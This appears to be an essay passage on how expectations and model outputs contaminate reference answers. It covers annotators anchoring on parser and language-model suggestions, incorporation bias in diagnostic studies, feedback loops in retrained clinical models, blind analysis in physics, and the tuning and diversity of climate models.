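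Five students with months of experience in grammatical analysis worked on 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second corrected it. A third corrected the output of the parser Turbo, and a fourth that of another parser, RBG. The students who made corrections did not know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis, and they had to explicitly approve or change the analysis of every word. The table gives the percentage of words that each parser attached to the right word with the right grammatical relation.

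| Source of the reference answers | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysis, corrected | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human reference answers, but each outscored the other when the reference answers were based on its own output. More than a third of Turbo's apparent errors disappeared when the annotators had started from its analysis. Each parser also scored higher against reference answers based on the other's output, because the two made some of the same choices where people chose differently.

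The higher scores could still have been deserved if the parsers had drawn attention to things the human analysts missed. So for each sentence, a fifth student ranked the competing answers without knowing their source. These judges preferred the human-based answer in 57–64% of the disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of label. The parsers had improved some answers, but on balance they made the reference answers worse. The preference for the human version rose to 74–85% where an annotator had approved something that only one parser proposed. It nearly vanished for most labels that both parsers had proposed. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that annotators review only what several parsers agree on and annotate the rest from scratch.

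### Incorporation bias

Medical researchers call this problem incorporation bias, which *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes as the error that arises when the test under study is part of the standard used to judge it. One study examined how well X-rays and CT scans detect a blocked or broken shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The study's reference answer was the doctors' decision to operate, which doctors normally make after looking at the scans.

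Suppose doctors would diagnose 100 cases correctly without a test, and the test is right in 80 of them. If the doctors see the test result first and adopt it in half of the 20 cases where it is wrong, they misdiagnose ten cases, and their accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Measured against their diagnoses, the test appears 90% accurate, although its true accuracy is still 80%.

More generally, if the test's true accuracy is *a* and doctors adopt a share *d* of its errors, its measured accuracy is

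*a* + (1 − *a*)*d*.

Poor tests gain the most apparent accuracy. When *d* is one half, a test that is right in 50 cases appears to be right in 75, so it seems to trail the better test by 15 points when it really trails by 30.

Doctors also make mistakes, and a test can correct some of them. Suppose a test is right in 80 of 100 cases, and doctors working without it misdiagnose ten of those 80 but no others. Scored against their diagnoses, the test has an accuracy of 70%, which is ten points too low. If the doctors see its result first and adopt it in half of all disagreements, they correct five of their mistakes but make ten new ones. The test's measured accuracy is then 85%, which is five points too high, and the doctors' true accuracy has dropped from 90% to 85%.

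So neither procedure gives the right figure when the doctors are fallible. The protocol for a trial of bowel scans, *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, describes this trade-off. No single test settles whether a patient has Crohn's disease in the small bowel, so a panel of experts decides. If the panel sees the scans under study, the scans may look more accurate than they are, but without them the panel may get the diagnosis wrong. A panel could form an opinion before seeing the scans, but the organisers considered this impractical for such a large trial.

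### Approving a language model's suggestions

The effect can be much larger when a task leaves more room for interpretation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment, one whose plan was published in advance, with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main task, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccines in New York and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Some worked alone, and others saw themes suggested by a language model. Five workers judged each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it.

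Schroeder and colleagues scored the language models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrongly added and missed themes. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the answers of unassisted workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, also with its answers unchanged.

The suggestions changed the findings as well as the scores. Unassisted workers found people basing their vaccine decisions on data in only four excerpts, but workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found this in 19. The assisted results would give a health department a different idea of why people chose to be vaccinated.

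Workers with suggestions also reported more confidence in their answers. They did not work faster, and their failure rate on simple checks of whether they understood the task did not change significantly. The share of GPT-4's suggested themes that all five workers chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the program highlighted its choices in advance. Researchers usually treat agreement among annotators as a sign of reliability, but it was less informative here because all five had seen the same suggestions.

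The experiment can't show whether the assisted answers were worse, because these themes have no independent answer key. Agreement was higher between GPT-4 and Llama (0.62) than between either model and the unassisted workers, so the models' answers may reflect a different reading of the themes from most people's rather than errors. The workers were not specialists, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether specialists would be harder to influence. The students in the parsing experiment had far more training than these workers and still moved towards the programs' answers.

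### When moving towards the model improves the answer

To tell whether experts learned from a model's answer or anchored on it, researchers need reference answers that do not depend on the model's output. Even independent answers may be poor. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ground(less) Truth* that studies of people working with AI usually score decisions against whatever labels are available, which are often imperfect proxies for what the experts care about.

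Exam questions avoid much of this difficulty. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians who work in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the answer of a language-model system called CORA, along with passages from medical guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

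The physicians switched answers in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and CORA was right. They kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases (64.6%) where they had been right and CORA was wrong, so they did not simply defer to it.

The study's counts also give a range for how CORA would have scored if the physicians' answers had been the standard. CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions. It would have scored between 64% and 70% against the physicians' unaided answers, and between 78% and 87% against their final answers. The exact figures depend on how often CORA and the physicians chose the same wrong option. Showing the physicians CORA's answers therefore raised its measured accuracy considerably, but also brought it closer to the true figure, because the physicians mostly moved towards CORA when it was right. A rise in agreement with a model does not by itself show that the experts'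 judgment has become worse.

The study had no control group, so some physicians might have improved just by thinking again. The counts give little support to this explanation, because physicians never found the right answer on second thought in the 44 decisions where both their first answer and CORA's were wrong. But the wrong suggestion may have discouraged them from looking further.

CORA's supporting passages made a large difference. When CORA contradicted a physician's right answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one passage seemed to. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to switch may have rated them more generously. Still, the result suggests a risk of double counting, because the passages look like a second source even though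 the same system chose them.

An image-based trial found similar benefits. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a program's help. In 9.1% of these, the assisted diagnosis was correct and the unassisted one had been wrong. The answer the program showed was wrong in only 120 cases, or 2.3%. A pathologist who copied every answer would have done very well, so we can learn little from the trial about how pathologists would cope with a less accurate program.

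*AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. The order of the opinions may matter less than one would expect. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested ways for doctors and an AI system to work together on a diagnosis. According to *AI Consilium*, diagnoses were better than those made with conventional resources whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. But the doctors working with the AI were not reliably better than the AI alone, which suggests that they either contributed little knowledge that the AI lacked or did not use that knowledge well.

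### Wrong advice and experienced experts

These average gains depend on how often the model is right. Experimenters can study the effect of its errors by inserting them deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of this kind, which tested for the tendency to accept automated advice uncritically. NEJM Clinician reports that the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and had the option of consulting ChatGPT on six invented cases, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received some with serious mistakes and scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. A newsletter, AI-Rx, reports average scores of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second, with mistakes in three of the six cases.

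Training and freedom to ignore the advice did not fully protect the physicians in this trial. But the comparison group had correct advice, which probably helped it. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore exist because the misled physicians lacked that help, and the trial can't separate this from the harm of being misled.

Experience seems to partly protect experts from following a model's wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *The Influence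 of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more training gave strong protection, but its sample was small and the doctors judged written cases, not images.

In all these studies, experience means experience with the subject. It may protect people by giving them a separate source of answers. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms without a program can compare its suggestion with their own judgment. Climate scientists have gained much of their experience from models, so more years in the field won't necessarily make them more independent of those models.

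Short experiments can't show how strongly models influence experts who have used them for years. They measure the response to one answer on one case, usually within an hour or so. Long-term users have no first answer made without the model to compare with their present one, and nobody can randomly assign young scientists to careers with and without models.

Long use of a model could make experts more or less likely to defer to it. A doctor who finds out what happened to her patients may learn where the model fails and trust it less in those cases. But she may also stop checking a model that is almost always right. Climate scientists will not find out in time how well a model predicted the climate of 2100. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up 35% of their right answers when CORA was wrong, but there is no good reason to apply that figure to a climate scientist's view of climate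 sensitivity.

### When influenced decisions become training data

A hospital doctor's decision can also enter the records that developers use to build the next model. This kind of loop can occur without AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* explains that studies of diagnosed patients influence what doctors know about a disease, which affects whom they diagnose. For example, if doctors wrongly believe that a disease is rare in women, they will miss more cases in women, and studies of diagnosed patients will seem to confirm the belief.

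In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated what happens when developers retrain a model on decisions it has influenced. They used 31,269 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. About 10% of the patients had died, and the model had to predict which ones.

In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die. The doctor believes it and provides palliative care, which relieves suffering but does not treat the disease, and the patient dies. The hospital's records now show a correct prediction. The prediction helped to make itself true, as the traders' option formula did.

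A simplified example shows how the error grows. Suppose 900 patients would survive with treatment, and the model wrongly predicts death for 20% of them, or 180. If the doctors always trust the model and withhold treatment, those 180 die, and the records show 720 survivors and no false alarms. The developers have set the model's threshold to allow false alarms for 20% of survivors, so they now lower it until the model also flags 144 of the 720. In the next group of 900 such patients, the model will raise false alarms for 324, or 36%. After another round the figure is 49%, although the developers see 20% in their records each time.

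AUC, the usual measure of a model's performance, can stay the same even when false alarms increase. It is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, so lowering the threshold doesn't change it. In one of Adam and colleagues' simulations, AUC stayed stable while the false alarm rate kept rising.

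The rise was slower when the developers kept the original, uninfluenced records in the training data. Retraining on the latest year alone was among the worst choices, though it can be good practice when medical records or patients change. In one test, a model that was never updated outperformed one that learned from the influenced records, even though the updated model had been much better with clean records.

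Adam and colleagues also varied how often the simulated doctors accepted a false alarm, from half the time to always, and the rise was slower when they accepted fewer. In another test, the doctors trusted the model less as its false alarm rate on the original data increased. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose threshold had shifted so that it looked better on the original data while getting worse on new patients.

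Adam and colleagues simulated these repeated updates without involving real doctors or patients, and they call their study a worst-case analysis. It assumes that every false alarm a doctor accepts ends in a recorded death. In practice, patients may survive despite a wrong prediction, and doctors may notice that the alarms have become too frequent. The simulation shows that the loop can cause serious errors under these assumptions, but not how often it occurs in hospitals.

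The crudest practical remedy they tested worked best. Before each update, they removed the records of every new patient whose death the model had predicted, even when the prediction was right. This came closest to the result of removing exactly the corrupted records, which nobody could identify in practice. Removing only the low-confidence predictions worked worse than removing recorded deaths at random.

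## Do hiding results and building different models break the loop?

Thompson proposed breaking the feedback loop by hiding a model's results from its developers, which can stop them from steering it towards the answer they expect, and by building very different models, which can produce answers nobody expected. Both methods would weaken the loop, but experts would still have to write the plan that a blind team follows and decide whether a strange new model deserves attention.

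### Committing before the model exists

Thompson's stricter proposal is that modelling groups preregister their models before development starts. The published plan would name the processes the model will represent, the observations for tuning it, separate observations for testing it, and the formula for scoring how well it matches the test observations. The group would then develop the model blind. It could finish the code without test runs, or give the plan to a programmer who doesn't know enough climate science to tell whether the output looks good. Finally, it would publish every result, however odd.

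The plan could include rules for disregarding a model, for example if its North Atlantic freezes over, as long as the group justifies each rule beforehand. It could even include tuning to twentieth-century temperatures, but the group could not keep adjusting the settings until the result looked best. Under such a plan, the Hamburg group could still have set a ceiling of 4 K for climate sensitivity, but only before it saw the 7 K result, and it would have had to publish the 7 K version anyway.

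That would help readers a lot, because they could see what the ceiling had removed. But the same experts would set the ceiling, based on the same expectation, whether they did it in the plan or afterwards. Preregistration removes the judgments that people make in response to a result, but not the ones they already held. The experts also know how much the world has warmed when they write the plan, so the test data may influence which processes they include even if nobody tunes to those data.

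Blind development can also make programming mistakes harder to catch. A strange result is often the first sign of a mistake, and a programmer who can't tell a realistic climate from an unrealistic one may miss an error that a climate scientist would spot on the first map. The plan can partly make up for this by listing checks that don't reveal the answer, such as whether the code conserves energy and water.

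### How far off were physicists' error bars?

Physics is a good place to look for the effect of expectations, because later experimenters often measure the same constant much more precisely. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined historical measurements and recommended values and found that the reported uncertainties consistently understated the actual errors. They defined a "surprise index", the share of new results that lie more than 2.3 old standard deviations from the old result. If the old error bars had been right, this share would have been about 2%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put the actual share at about 10 to 40%.

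This allows a rough comparison with ordinary overconfidence, because about 98% of a normal distribution lies within 2.3 standard deviations of its average. When researchers ask experts and lay people for 98% ranges on questions with checkable answers, 20 to 45% of the true values typically fall outside those ranges. Physicists measuring constants did only somewhat better.

In a reprint of their paper, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) describe two large errors. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge turned out 15 years later to be wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Hiding the result from Millikan would not have corrected that value. The second error was in a number that describes a slight difference in the behaviour of matter and antimatter. Six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but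 later, more accurate ones differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nothing known about the experiments explained the gap. Either the feedback loop or a faulty input used in all six experiments could produce results that agree with each other and miss in the same direction.

Overconfidence seems to be worse in projections than in measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a statistical distribution that allows for overconfidence by treating the ratio of the real to the stated standard deviation as uncertain. When fitted to past errors, it gives a physical measurement about a 25% chance of missing by more than two stated standard deviations, instead of the expected 5%. For projections of population and energy use, the chance is almost 50%. The energy forecasters didn't say how probable the range between their lower and upper values was, so the energy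 figures depend on the analysts' assumption that it was 68%.

### Laboratories that did not know the answer

A much larger comparison includes laboratories that had no expected value to aim for. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty, √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²), where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the stated standard uncertainties. The table gives the share of pairs that differed by more than two and more than five times their combined uncertainty.

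| Measurements | More than 2 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

In the comparisons between laboratories, each laboratory measured the same thing, such as a mass standard or pieces of one archaeological sample. Because none knew the expected value or the others' results, none could stop looking for errors when they reached a familiar number. Their results disagreed the most, which might suggest that expectations hide a lot of disagreement elsewhere.

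Bailey also found that physics measurements published at about the same time agree more closely with each other, which he attributes to either expectations or shared methods. He thinks removing the influence of expectations would probably make large disagreements in physics more common. If so, a field that started to hide results would at first look less reliable, although its stated uncertainties would be easier to check.

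But the laboratories in the last group also did different work, including toxicology and tests for genetic contamination of food. Bailey looked separately at six experienced national laboratories. When they measured physical standards such as length and mass, their results disagreed roughly as often as their stated uncertainties implied, apart from a modest excess of large differences. The same laboratories did much worse on chemical analyses, such as measuring the amount of mercury in salmon. The laboratories had no expected value in either case, so the difficulty of the measurement probably explains much of the gap between fields.

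Blind modellers can also miss large errors because they don't know what result to expect. In these comparisons, one laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 becquerels per kilogram, with an uncertainty of 0.82, when the true value was about 31. Anyone who expected a number near 31 would have looked for the mistake.

### Hiding the answer behind an offset

Physicists have a method that lets them keep checking their work without knowing where it is heading. In blind analysis, researchers hide the result from themselves until they have fixed the analysis. Joshua Klein and Aaron Roodman's 2005 review of its use in nuclear and particle physics describes several forms, one of which uses a hidden offset. A computer draws a random number *R*, keeps it secret and adds it to the result *x*, so the team sees only

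*y* = *x* + *R*.

The team looks for faults, decides which data to exclude and estimates the uncertainty, all while looking at *y*. When everyone agrees that the analysis is finished, they reveal *R*, subtract it and publish what remains.

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100 and the accepted value is 97. An experiment has three faults, which add 4, add 2 and subtract 3, so the first result is 103. Removing the first two faults brings the result down to the accepted 97. A team that can see its results will probably stop too early, like Grossman's spreadsheet users, and leave the third fault in place.

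With a hidden offset of −20, the team would have seen 83, then 79, then 77, none of which would have given it a reason to stop. It would have completed its planned checks, found the third fault and arrived at 80, which becomes 100 once the offset is removed. Blinding changes when people stop searching but doesn't make them better at finding faults, so the blind team would also have published 97 if its planned checks could not have found the third one.

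The offset must also be large enough. Suppose the team expects *x* to lie near some value, with a standard deviation of *s*, and the computer draws *R* from a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ. When the team sees *y*, its best guess of *x* moves from the expected value towards *y* by a fraction of

*s*² / (*s*² + τ²).

The fraction is 90% if τ is a third of *s*, so the offset hides almost nothing, but it falls to 10% if τ is three times *s*. Some experiments also multiply *x* by a secret +1 or −1, so that the team can't tell whether a correction raised or lowered the result.

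The evidence that blind analysis works is mostly indirect. The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended it to other sciences in a 2015 article in *Nature*. They wrote that physicists had noticed new estimates of constants were closer to published values than measurement error should have allowed. This is consistent with how often later values surprised people, because a field's estimates can stay close to a wrong value for years and then move away from it. Klein and Roodman more cautiously call the evidence that such bias affected past measurements circumstantial. A better test would be to give the same data to many teams, hide the result from half of them, and compare how far each half ended up from a value that only the organisers knew.

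Climate modellers could quite easily hide a model's climate sensitivity from its developers, since it is a single number. A colleague outside the team would run the test and keep the result private, while the developers continued to use maps of rainfall and sea ice to find mistakes. But developers who have read about the Hamburg model know that stronger mixing in shallow clouds can lower the sensitivity, so they could steer towards a familiar value without seeing the number.

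### Would an untuned model drift?

Many modellers would object that a climate model needs tuning just to stay near the observed climate. If its settings let in too much sunlight or let out too little heat, the simulated planet warms until its energy budget balances at a higher temperature. Hourdin, Ferster and colleagues (2023) report in *Toward machine-assisted tuning avoiding the underestimation of uncertainty in climate change projections* that, in the model of the Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace in Paris, a change of 1 watt per square metre in the energy balance shifts the global surface temperature by about 1 K. At that rate, an error of 5 watts per square metre would make the simulated world about 5 K too warm or too cold.

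The Paris group also tested the atmosphere model with randomly chosen settings. They asked experts for a plausible range for each of 18 settings, without regard to the values in the existing model. Then they drew 250 random combinations from these ranges and scored a short simulation of each on 14 measures of sunlight, heat and rainfall. None came close enough to the targets on all 14, so the objection is right about a model that nobody tunes.

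It is much weaker against tuning by a rule that the group fixes in advance. The Paris group used a procedure called history matching, which rules out bad settings instead of searching for the best ones. They fitted a fast statistical stand-in, an "emulator", to the first 250 simulations, so that they could estimate the results of many thousands of other combinations without running the model. For each measure they calculated

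*I* = |*E* − *O*| / √(*T* + *V*),

where *E* is the emulator's estimate, *O* is the target, *T* is the squared error they were willing to tolerate, and *V* is the emulator's own variance. They discarded a combination if *I* exceeded 3 on too many measures, and drew the next round of simulations from what was left. In the second round 9 of 200 simulations were close enough on every measure, and in the third 14 of 180. Nine of these 23 also had an energy balance within 0.5 watts of the target.

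The group then connected four of the nine versions to the full ocean model, and the global temperature stayed acceptable in all four. The procedure had kept the model near the observed climate without using climate sensitivity as a target.

But the targets came partly from an earlier model. For the energy balance, the group aimed for the hand-tuned version's 2.7 watts rather than the observed value, because they knew from experience that 2.7 watts gave roughly the right ocean temperature. Most of the other measures also came from the earlier hand-tuning. Hourdin and colleagues say that such methods cannot and should not replace expertise. Their procedure turns expert choices into numbers that others can inspect and change, which is most of what preregistration could achieve here.

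### One model with many sensitivities

Varying a model's settings is also the easiest way to deliberately build different models. In 2005, David Stainforth and colleagues reported in *Nature* on thousands of simulations that volunteers had run on their home computers, using versions of a British climate model with different settings. Versions that seemed as realistic as other leading models of the time had climate sensitivities ranging from less than 2 K to more than 11 K.

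The experiment showed that one set of equations could produce warming far outside the range of 1.5 to 4.5 K that modellers had in mind. But the fact that a model can produce 11 K of warming does not make it plausible. The simulations used a simplified ocean, and a model can match today's average climate and still respond wrongly to carbon dioxide.

The Paris study used a stricter screen and found a smaller range. In a quick test, the nine acceptable versions had sensitivities between 2.7 and 4.6 K, compared with 3.8 K for the original model. The group then ran the full test on four that differed strongly and got values from 3.7 to 5.3 K, compared with 4.6 K for the original. Two of the four would probably have failed the group's usual inspection, one because it had too few clouds and the other because an important Atlantic current kept weakening. The other two represented today's climate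 about as well as the original, and they had the lowest and highest sensitivities of the four.

The group could therefore have submitted 3.7 K or 5.3 K to CMIP6 if it had found those settings first. Users of the archive saw 4.6 K and could not have known this. The original and its four variants together cover about half the range of the international ensemble, which is why the paper's title refers to underestimated uncertainty.

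Because the group picked versions for their contrast, the spread shows which results were possible, not how often they would occur. The versions also had to match only the present climate, so the 5.3 K version might fail against past warming. Hourdin and colleagues want modellers to use that test carefully. The institute had run the original model 33 times over the historical period, changing only the starting conditions, and five runs matched the observed trends, so a single run that warms too fast is weak evidence against a version.

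Simon Tett and colleagues reached a rather different conclusion in *Does Model Calibration Reduce Uncertainty in Climate Projections?*. They used an automatic method to find the settings that best fit the observed atmosphere, mainly in HadAM3, a model more than 20 years old. Quite different settings fitted well but gave similar projections. The uncertainty in climate sensitivity was about two to six times smaller than in CMIP5 or CMIP6. Tett and colleagues conclude that most of the uncertainty in projections probably comes from how modellers represent small-scale processes, and so from a model's structure.

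The two groups disagree partly because they were looking for different things. Tett and colleagues wanted the best fits, while Hourdin and colleagues in Paris accepted every version within a tolerance and then picked contrasting cases. Versions that all score close to the best possible will often resemble each other more than versions that are merely good enough. Hourdin and colleagues distrust the search for a best version because it can force a model to match the chosen measures at the expense of everything else. That concern is reasonable, but differences in model structure could still matter a great deal, since even the extremes they found cover only half of the ensemble's range.

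Another comparison also suggests that changing the settings produces a limited kind of variety. The Paris group compared the least and most sensitive versions of its model when each had warmed by 5.5 K after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The least sensitive version took about 65 years to get there and the most sensitive about 17, but their maps of warming and rainfall change looked much alike. The settings had changed how fast this model warmed far more than where it warmed, so a planner concerned with one region would learn little from having both versions.

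### Why many models can have little variety

If structure matters most, modellers need models with different equations, but many of the models in an international ensemble are related. Jebeile and Crucifix point out that a centre may submit several models that share large amounts of code, and that centres borrow components from each other. For example, several climate models contain the same sea-ice model, CICE. In 2013 Reto Knutti, David Masson and Andrew Gettelman published a family tree of climate models based on similarities in their output. Most models in the new generation closely resembled their predecessors, and some also shared ideas and code with models from other centres.

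Jebeile and Crucifix consider assembling an ensemble automatically from interchangeable parts. Five atmosphere models, four ocean models and three sea-ice models would give 60 combinations. But if climate sensitivity depends mainly on clouds, which are simulated in the atmosphere model, the 60 combinations would give only about five different answers. If all five atmosphere models treat clouds in the same wrong way, there may be only one answer.

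It is also unclear what a representative set of models would represent. A group can choose a range for a model's numerical settings and sample it evenly. But Parker, whose argument Jebeile and Crucifix take up, observes that nobody can list all the adequate ways to build a climate model, let alone sample them systematically. The set is especially likely to miss extreme but possible outcomes, because each centre submits its best guess.

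Jebeile and Crucifix also suggest seeing an ensemble as a sample of the judgments of modelling teams. On this view, variety requires different people as well as different code. Thompson's most radical suggestion, which follows the same logic, is to fund a new climate centre, perhaps in Africa or Bangladesh, and hire people who have no experience of conventional climate modelling. She also imagines a climate model that describes plants and ecosystems in great detail and reduces the atmosphere to a couple of equations.

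### Who could judge an unfamiliar model?

A very different model could be valuable even if it were not very accurate. If twenty models have errors with a correlation of 0.5, adding twenty more of the same kind would raise the effective number of sources by only 0.05. Adding a single model whose errors are unrelated to theirs but typically four times as large would raise it by 1/16, or about 0.06.

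The calculation assumes that the assessor knows how crude the outsider is and gives it a weight of about 3%. If she wrongly believed it to be as accurate as each of the other models and unrelated to them, she would give it a weight of 34%, and the typical error of her combined estimate would double.

Nobody would know how much weight to give an unfamiliar model. The usual scores would help little, because a model with a couple of equations for the atmosphere could not produce most of the 14 measures that the Paris group used. Experts who rejected an unfamiliar model because its climate looked unrealistic would be relying on a sense of realism acquired from conventional models. If they excused every failure because the model was different, they would have no test left. The case for unusual models therefore depends on preregistration. Their builders and critics would need to agree in advance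 which observations the model must match and which failures would count against it.

Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues make a more moderate case for variety. They want funders to divide money equitably, though not necessarily equally, between the large climate models, which now attract most of it, and several other existing strategies. They leave the details to later work. Scientists have lobbied for US$250 million a year to develop global models with a grid spacing of about a kilometre. A 2023 summit in Berlin called for three to five centres at €300 million each per year, or €0.9 to 1.5 billion a year in total.

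They argue, in part, that finer and more complex models have not always reduced the uncertainty of projections. Simpler models also need far less computing, so even a small share of this money could pay for many different ones. But someone who studies local storms may need the fine grid, and a simpler model that leaves out storms can't replace it.

Alternatives to large climate models may not provide independent estimates of quantities such as climate sensitivity. Machine-learning models can learn from weather records, but those records don't cover a much warmer world. If developers fill the gap with simulations, the new models will inherit the older models' errors. In some simplified climate models, the user sets the sensitivity directly, so the results aren't evidence of its true value. Storylines, which trace how a particular event could unfold in a warmer climate, can draw on evidence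 from outside the large models, but they usually don't assign probabilities.

Baldissera Pacchetti and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they don't treat the strategies as competing estimates of one number. They argue that different decisions need different kinds of information. A city preparing for floods may get more from a few well-chosen storylines than from another large simulation, whether or not scientists have settled the value of climate sensitivity.

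## Can physical theory and past climates test models without relying on them?

Physical theory and past climates can test climate models, but nearly every such test relies partly on a model. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. If researchers use a climate model only to estimate how much sunlight the ice-age ice sheets reflected, their result can still count against a model whose clouds make it warm too much. If they also take the behaviour of clouds from a model, the result is much weaker evidence about clouds.

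### The feedback formula

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2 K if climate feedbacks did nothing. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker land and sea. Suppose all the feedbacks together turn each degree of warming into a further 0.65 degrees. The first 1.2 K then adds 0.78 K, which adds 0.51 K, and so on. The series adds up to

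*S* = *S*₀ / (1 − *f*),

where *S* is climate sensitivity, *S*₀ is the warming without feedbacks and *f* is the total feedback. With *f* at 0.65, *S* is 3.4 K.

The value of *S*₀ hardly depends on complex models. The Earth radiates heat to space roughly like a body at 255 K. Such a body radiates about 3.8 more watts per square metre for each degree it warms. Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the heat escaping to space by about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the planet would have to warm by about 1 K to restore the balance. Climate models, which do the same calculation region by region, give 1.2 K.

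Climate sensitivity rises more when the feedback factor, *f*, increases than it falls when *f* decreases by the same amount. Lowering *f* from 0.65 to 0.52 reduces sensitivity by 0.9 K, to 2.5 K, while raising it by the same amount, to 0.78, increases sensitivity by 2.0 K, to 5.5 K. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) uses this asymmetry to explain why published estimates have a long tail of high values. It assumes that *f* has a normal distribution, typically with an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* (Roe and Armour, 2011) gives the resulting 90% range as 2.1 to 8.6 K.

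Roe and Baker took these typical values from climate models. In one collection of models, *f* averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and in another 0.70 with 0.14. The formula converts the models' spread of feedbacks into a spread of sensitivities, so any error that all the models share carries over into the sensitivities. Roe and Baker also showed that their curve closely matched the results of the thousands of home-computer simulations by Stainforth and colleagues. Because that comparison uses a model to test the formula, it isn't an independent check on the model.

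The spread of *f* also depends on whether the individual feedbacks vary independently. Huybers (2010), in *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity*, found that they do not in 12 models from the IPCC's 2007 report. Models with strong cloud feedback tended to have weaker feedbacks from ice and water vapour. Without this compensation, the 95% range for climate sensitivity would have widened from 2.1–5.5 K to 1.9–8.0 K. At least some of the high values that Mauritsen and Roeckner found missing from ensembles could be missing for this reason. The compensation may have a physical cause, in which case the narrower range is right, or modellers may have produced it by tuning towards a familiar total.

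### Does the formula prove that the upper tail is long?

The formula implies a long upper tail only if each degree of warming has the same effect and the uncertainty in *f* is broad and roughly symmetric. Even then, as *Parameter estimation for computationally intensive nonlinear regression* (2009) points out, the argument gives a reason to expect a tail but doesn't determine its length.

Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, rejected the first condition. The formula keeps only the part of the planet's response that is proportional to the warming. As *f* approaches 1, this part shrinks to nothing, and the terms that Roe and Baker dropped become the ones that matter. If the most important of these grows with the square of the warming *T*, the balance is

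*R* = (1 − *f*)*T*/*λ*₀ + *aT*²,

where *R* is the forcing, *λ*₀ is the warming per watt without feedbacks and *a* is the strength of the extra term. At *f* = 1 the original formula gives infinite warming. The new equation gives √(*R*/*a*), which is 6.3 K for a forcing of 4 watts and an *a* of 0.1.

Roe and Baker (2011) replied in *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)* that *a* is too small to matter. They listed twelve published results in which it ranged from −0.06 to 0.06, and thought it would have to be almost ten times larger to reduce the skew significantly. Negative values make the tail longer. All twelve results came from climate models, so this defence of the simple formula assumes that complex models are right about how feedbacks change as the planet warms.

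Roe and Armour's figures also make the reply look a little too confident. They measured skew by dividing the distance between the median and the 95th percentile by the distance between the 5th percentile and the median, so a symmetric distribution scores 1. The plain formula scores 4.0. An *a* of 0.06 lowers the score to 2.8, and an *a* of 0.11 lowers it to 2.0 and eliminates the tail above about 8 K. A score of 1 would require an *a* of 1.2, which seems out of the question. Some skew is therefore very hard to avoid, but an *a* less than twice the largest value from the models would remove the most extreme sensitivities.

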